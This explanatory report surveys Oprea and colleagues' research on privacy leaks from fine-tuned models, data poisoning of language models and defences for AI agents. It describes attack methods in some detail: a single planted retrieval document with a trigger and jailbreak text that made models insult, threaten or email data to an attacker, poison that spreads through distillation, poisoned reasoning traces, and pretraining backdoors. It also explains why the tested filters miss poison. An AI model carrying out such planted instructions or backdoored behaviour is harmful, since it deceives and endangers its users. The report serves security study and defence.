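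Better attacks have since closed much of that gap. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, chose the worst starting weights they could, which the proofs allow. Where the proved bound was 10, they measured 7.21 and 6.95 on samples of 1,000 records from two image data sets, and 6.48 and 4.96 on the full sets. So the proved bounds are fairly close to the real privacy loss for worst-case starting weights. Ordinary random weights may well give more privacy, but no proof guarantees it.

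Training a model hundreds of times is impractical for large systems. Oprea worked on two later audits. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) added randomisation to the audit. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023) estimated privacy loss during the single training run that produces the model, without needing to know the model's design. The team proved the estimate correct for the Gaussian mechanism, a basic way of adding noise, and tested it on standard federated learning data.

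Audits can also catch mistakes in code, and *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) recommended that developers use them for this purpose. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) audited four published private-training methods against their claimed guarantees. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) also examines the gap between proved and measured privacy.

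### Leaks through fine-tuning

Many companies take a model that someone else has pretrained on a large data set and fine-tune it on a smaller set of their own. Engineers often treat the pretraining data as public and protect only the fine-tuning data. In *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023; conference version 2024), Abascal, Wu, Oprea and a colleague showed that an attacker can learn about the pretraining data by querying only the fine-tuned model.

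In one case, a photograph of a dugong, a sea mammal, was in the pretraining data, but the fine-tuned model had no "dugong" label. When shown the photograph, this model was more confident in "elephant" and "platypus" than models pretrained without the photograph, while its confidence in "scissors" barely differed from theirs. The attack therefore uses the confidence scores for all the labels. The attacker pretrains and fine-tunes 128 shadow models, then trains a small classifier on their scores to tell whether the photograph was in the pretraining data.

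Researchers often summarise such attacks by AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. On one image task, TMI reached 0.78, compared with 0.83 for an attacker who could query the pretrained model directly. A TMI attacker needs confidence scores, knowledge of the model's design and training method, and data similar to both training sets, so few outsiders could run it as tested. Fine-tuning with differential privacy did not stop the leak, because its guarantee covers only the fine-tuning records. The guarantee can also mislead a person whose record is in both sets.

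Language models raise a further problem, since one person may contribute hundreds of texts. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested whether an attacker could tell that someone's writing was in the fine-tuning data without having any of the texts used. The attacker, in this work with Oprea, needs a few other texts by that person, the probability the fine-tuned model gives to each, and a similar reference model that has not trained on the person's writing. For *m* texts, the attacker computes

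*T = (1/m) × Σ log(probability under the fine-tuned model / probability under the reference model).*

The reference model corrects for texts that are easy for any model to predict. If three texts are 2, 1.5 and 0.9 times as likely under the fine-tuned model as under the reference model, *T* is about 0.33. A value above a chosen threshold suggests that the person's writing was in the data.

The AUC was 0.88 for emails from the company Enron, 0.66 for news sites and 0.56 for Reddit comments. The Enron data had 136 senders, whose emails often contained names and signatures, while the Reddit data had more than 5,000 users. Distinctive habits add to the risk. The AUC on Reddit rose to 0.65 when the researchers inserted the same ten tokens (words or pieces of words) into every comment by a user.

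Clipping alone had no effect. Stopping early helped little because, on the news data, the attack reached 95% of its final AUC after 5% of the fine-tuning. Removing duplicate articles lowered the AUC from 0.66 to 0.59. Cutting each test user's contribution from 100 documents to five lowered the AUC from 0.77 almost to chance, but discarding so much data is practical only for a company with many users.

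Differential privacy at ε = 32 reduced the attack's AUC on Enron from 0.88 to 0.68. It also raised the model's error on new text from 2.43 to 2.67 and lengthened training from 1.5 hours to 24. With false alarms held to 1%, the share of members the attack found rose from 4.4% to 10.3%. These figures match three and seven people out of 68, half the senders, so the increase may be chance. The guarantee covered single emails, so it was weak for people with many emails. For someone with 279 emails, the median in this data, even ε = 2 per email allows a total ε of 558.

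Fine-tuned models can leak personal details as well as membership. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tried to recover a named person's city, email address and date of birth. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, added invented personal details in follow-up conversations, and fine-tuned several models on this data. The attacker needs the person's name and the model's probabilities for each next token, but not the model's internal values or the model before fine-tuning.

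Their method, COVA, keeps many partial answers because an answer with an unlikely start can still be likely overall. For example, "12/1" may at first seem more likely than "12/3", even though "12/31" turns out to be more likely than "12/11". For cities and dates, COVA also checks how likely each answer is without the person's name, so that common answers do not displace memorised ones.

When an attacker had only a name, COVA's first 50 guesses included the right city in 15.7% of attempts on the medical data, compared with 8.6% for the best earlier method. For email addresses, the rates were 15.9% for COVA and 10.1% for the earlier method. The model already got 11.1% of cities and 7.9% of email addresses before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning added about five percentage points for cities and eight for email addresses. The rate for dates of birth stayed below 1%. An attacker who had the original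 conversation with the personal details removed got 23.5% of cities, 19.9% of email addresses and 2.5% of dates of birth.

Larger models leaked more. Fine-tuning raised the share of email addresses the attack found within five guesses by 4.8 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 13.8 points for one with 14 billion. The attack also worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which outsiders can use only through its online interface. These rates may overstate the risk for some companies, because Furukawa and Oprea put the personal details into the assistant's replies, which fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce.

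One defence is to remove personal details from the data before fine-tuning. Furukawa and Oprea tried this with Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that replaces them with placeholders. It missed nearly half of the locations and labelled some medication quantities as dates of birth. General measures of text quality fell only slightly, but the model learned to write placeholders where a user needed a real name or address. Placeholders appeared in about 36% of the medical answers that called for personal details and 15% of the legal ones.

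## Can language models and AI agents be protected from poisoned data?

Language models and AI agents can so far be only partly protected from poisoned data. A language model learns from data in several stages, and attackers can exploit each one. The pretraining text comes mostly from the web, and the fine-tuning data is usually a set of questions with good answers. Developers may then use the model's own answers to train a smaller model. A company that deploys the model may also connect it to documents or apps that outsiders can alter. Since 2024 Oprea and her co-authors have tested attacks at several of these points. The automatic filters they tried in some of these tests missed most of the poisoned data.

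### One planted document

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called a retriever finds the passages most relevant to a user's question, and the language model reads them before answering. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can create a backdoor in such a system by planting a single document, without retraining the model. The trigger is an ordinary name that users will type on their own, such as "iPhone".

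The retriever turns every question and passage into a list of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The team adjusted the document's wording until its numbers were close to those of questions containing the trigger and far from those of the same questions without it, so the retriever picks the document only when a question contains the trigger. The document carries an instruction for the language model and, for models that would otherwise refuse, extra text that overcomes their safety training.

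The main tests used a collection of more than 8 million passages and four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In one version, the attacker wanted hostile answers about a company or a celebrity. The models gave such answers to 80% to 96% of questions with the attack and never without it. In another version, the attacker wanted the model to refuse to answer, and it refused 67% to 100% of the time. Those rates overstate the attack's effect, because the models often refused without it. With "Spotify" as the trigger, Gemma-7B refused 57.3% of questions before the attack and 66.7% after it.

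More harmful goals were harder to achieve. Vicuna-7B insulted the user in 52% of tests, and Llama 3 8B made threats in 28%. When Llama 3 8B had access to an email tool, it tried to send the retrieved text to the attacker 64% of the time. For OpenAI's closed models, the team tested only whether the attack could make them refuse to answer, and could not use their internals to tailor the document. The attack worked on 51% to 68% of questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% to 25% with GPT-4. These models are all several generations old, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

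The attack also worked on Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA product that answers questions about files on the user's computer, even though Chaudhari and colleagues did not know how its retriever was built. They reported the problem to NVIDIA. They also discussed several defences, such as checking where documents come from, but left the design of a strong one to later work.

### Poison that grows in distillation

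Distillation trains a small student model on the answers of a larger teacher. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which an attacker slips examples into the teacher's fine-tuning data, perhaps as one of the many contractors who write such data. Most of the tests used adverts for an invented shop.

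In the targeted version, the attacker poisons 25 of the teacher's 10,000 training examples to make adverts appear only in summaries of product reviews. In the broad version, the attacker poisons 50 to make adverts appear everywhere. The table shows how often the advert appeared in the answers of each poisoned teacher and its student.

| Teacher and student | Targeted task: teacher | Targeted task: student | Broad attack, unseen tasks: teacher | Broad attack, unseen tasks: student |
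|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, Gemma2-2B | 69.4% | 76.9% | 5.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2-14B, Qwen2-7B | 93.2% | 95.6% | 1.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2-14B, Gemma2-2B | 93.2% | 97.2% | 1.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B | 55.6% | 74.6% | 4.4% | 44.8% |

The rise from 69.4% to 76.9% is no larger than the variation between training runs, though all four pairs showed an increase. The increase on unseen tasks is much clearer, probably because the advert was so common in the student's training data that the student learned to include it in its answers generally. In the broad attack on the first pair, only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples contained the advert, but the poisoned teacher then put it into about 69% of its answers on the student's training tasks.

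The same method made models insert phishing links, set children's poems in the United States and write code that generates guessable passwords. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about either model, but does need a sample of the kinds of questions the student's developers will later ask the teacher. For a common task such as summarising reviews, an attacker could probably guess these.

Chaudhari and colleagues tried three kinds of filter on the poisoned examples. The first used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, because tampered text might read oddly. The poisoned answers averaged 7.8 and the clean ones 14.1, so the filter would have removed clean data first. Detectors for toxic or prejudiced language didn't help either, since a poisoned answer can be a polite advert that contains neither. The third filter used another language model, Qwen2-32B,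 to score each example for bias of any kind, but the scores for poisoned and clean examples looked the same.

A filter designed to detect the attacker's specific goal would do better, but the defender does not know that goal. The team therefore suggested, but did not test, writing rules for each task and having a model flag examples that break them. One example of a rule is that a review summary must not recommend other products.

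### Altered reasoning with correct answers

Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often train them on public collections of worked solutions. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) studied the risk that these collections could be poisoned. The most popular one had about 76,000 downloads a month at the time. In their attack, the attacker changes only the reasoning and leaves the questions and correct final answers as they were, so a developer who checks only the answers won't detect the change.

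The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 1,000 worked solutions after altering the reasoning in ten of them, all on organic chemistry. In one test, the altered reasoning mentioned an invented chemistry textbook, and the model then recommended that book in 79% of its answers about study materials. In another, the chemistry solutions mentioned a particular VPN, a service that hides a user's network address. The model then recommended that VPN in 69% of its answers about online privacy, even though the training data contained no questions on that subject.

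Making a model repeat a factual error was harder than making it add a recommendation, perhaps because the model had learned the correct facts in pretraining. The planted error appeared in 43% of answers about a concept in chemistry and 22% of answers about the privacy that VPNs provide. The highest rate, 98%, was for code. The team altered 200 of 20,000 programming solutions, and the model then imported the wrong software library when asked for a program that collects data from websites.

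Training on the poisoned data also improved the model's scores. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 88.2%. The good examples would explain this gain, but a developer who compared scores before and after training would have good reason to keep the data.

The perplexity filter failed again. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is worse than discarding examples at random. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rated how consistent each piece of reasoning was, did a little better. But when the poison and its target were both about chemistry, removing 18% of the best-disguised poisoned examples also removed 14% of the clean ones. Gemini detected the poison more easily when the reasoning moved from chemistry to VPNs. A careful human reader might too, but Chaudhari and colleagues did not test human readers.

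### What makes a poisoning attack succeed

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to compare many versions of one attack. The poison makes a model include a chosen item, such as the year 1997 or any country in Central America, in its output for a single kind of task. The attack needs no trigger phrase because the task itself sets off the behaviour.

The team added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The main task was writing a poem from a title. Across 16 versions of the attack, an average of 38.8% of the poems contained the item. For 11 of the 12 models, at least one version succeeded more than 70% of the time. On other tasks, the item appeared in only 0.47% of outputs, and scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

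The design of the poison mattered much more than the size of the model, which made almost no difference. When each poisoned example mentioned a fixed item five times instead of once, the success rate rose from 26.0% to 57.7%. Models could also learn a whole category. In one version, the poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models went on to use an average of 39. With celebrity names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. Longer outputs were harder to poison. With a single mention, the success rate fell from 33.7% at 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000. On two story-writing tasks, the average success rates were only 22.0% and 12.3%.

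The training method made the largest difference. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original model fixed and training a small set of added numbers. The attack succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA but only 4.7% when the team fine-tuned the whole model. There are two reasons to doubt that full fine-tuning is an easy defence. Sun and colleagues used a learning rate ten times smaller for full fine-tuning, so each step changed the model less. In the distillation work, Chaudhari and colleagues fully fine-tuned a teacher model that then inserted phishing links in 82.8% of its answers on the target task.

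### Would this work outside the laboratory?

In all these experiments, the researchers added the poison directly to the training data. In practice, developers clean web text before pretraining and then train the model further on other data, which may undo the effect of any poison that remains. Early work also assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

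*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contradicted that last assumption. Oprea was not involved, but Xander Davies, one of her co-authors on the NIST taxonomy, was. The team pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

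The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. But they did not test whether poisoned data could get through data cleaning, or whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that commercial models receive. In a smaller experiment, further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

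Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, took up both questions. They imagined an attacker who uses software to post comments on websites, and simulated what would happen to those comments. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those survived filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

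*0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.*

At that rate, getting 250 comments into the data would take about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible for automated software. But 250 comments contain much less poison than 250 of Souly's documents, since the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues also trained models to test whether such comments could make a model favour one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. Even at the lowest poisoning rate, their largest model was trained on about 520,000 tokens of poison. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, that is about 10,000 comments, which would take nearly 8 million attempts.

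Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect. At the highest poisoning rate, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's company in 71.5% of tests after pretraining, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. This rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

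Cleaning and later training are therefore a fairly good defence against opinions planted in web comments, at least in models of this size. They do much less against poisoned data that enters during fine-tuning, when little further training follows. In the Thought-Transfer experiments, another round of fine-tuning on clean data reduced the attack's success only from 81% to 80%. Training a smaller model on preferred and rejected solutions reduced the attack's success from 60% to 51%, but the model's score on MATH-500 fell from 63.8% to 51.2%.

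### Oprea's public statements

*Poisoning Attacks Against Machine Learning*, which Oprea published with Anoop Singhal and Apostol Vassilev in November 2022, called for deeper study of machine learning's security before people use it in critical settings. In April 2023 she told The Economist that people would notice poison in closed, curated data sets. In NIST's January 2024 announcement of its taxonomy, she said that most attacks on AI systems are "fairly easy to mount" and that poisoning may take only a few dozen training samples.

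The last two statements can both be true, because the 2023 one was about whether anyone would spot poison in a certain kind of data, and the 2024 one was about how little poison an attacker needs. Her later experiments, with 10 to 50 poisoned examples, support the 2024 statement but make the 2023 one harder to rely on. Fine-tuning data is usually small and curated, but if outside contractors write it or strangers upload it, someone has to read it closely, because the automated checks did badly.

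Oprea's statements on defences are easily confused with NIST's. Vassilev, not Oprea, said in the 2024 announcement that the available defences lacked robust assurances. The 2025 edition of the taxonomy gives its six authors' collective view that most defences have been tested in experiments but not proven secure, and that new attacks may break them. Oprea does not appear to have commented publicly on extinction risk or AI timelines.

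### Limiting what an agent can do

If filters cannot reliably find malicious text, engineers can limit the damage it does. Much of Oprea's recent work takes this approach to AI agents, which use apps and contact other agents on a user's behalf. The poisoned data in these attacks is usually an indirect prompt injection, which reaches the model while the agent is working.

In many such systems, a language model plans a step, runs an app, reads the result and plans again, so a malicious app can steer the plan through its description or its output. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, separated these activities. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up some bank details and email them to someone:

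1. A language model writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, before it sees any app. The plan has one step that loads the bank details and another that sends the email.
2. The system matches each step to an installed app, then checks where the data will flow. If the email app has clearance only for personal data and the bank details are marked as financial, the system rejects the plan.
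3. The system runs each app in its own container, with only the privileges it needs. No language model reads what the apps return, so hidden instructions in their output have no effect.

Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an app returns malicious instructions. The attacker's app did not run in any of them. ACE also stopped three new attacks that the team had used to break IsolateGPT, an earlier defence.

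This protection made ACE less useful. With the best pair of models, GPT-4o for the abstract plan and o3-mini for the matching, ACE completed 75.2% of users' tasks, and most failures came from choosing the wrong app. With GPT-4o in both roles, it completed only 47.2%. The protection also depends on users labelling their sensitive data correctly, and ACE cannot stop an app that the plan properly calls from returning a false answer, such as a wrong price.

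*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) deals with contact between agents that belong to different people. Each user registers their agents with a central service, the Provider, and sets rules for who may contact them. To reach Alice's agent, Bob's agent contacts the Provider, which checks Alice's rules and hands over a one-time key. Alice's agent uses this key to issue a token that expires after a set time or number of requests. The two agents then talk directly until the token expires. Short-lived tokens leave a hijacked agent less time to do harm, but agents must go back to the Provider more often.

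The team tested SAGA on scheduling meetings, submitting expense reports and writing documents together. They reported very little slowdown and no loss in task performance. They also argued for the protocol's security by analysing it against a range of attackers. SAGA controls who may contact an agent and for how long, but an agent with permission can still send false or malicious text.

The design also assumes that the Provider follows the rules, although it may snoop on which agents are in contact. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) examines attacks from a compromised Provider and possible defences. Oprea also co-wrote *MUZZLE* (2026), which tests web agents by automatically planting malicious instructions in the pages they read and adapting those instructions to what the agents do.
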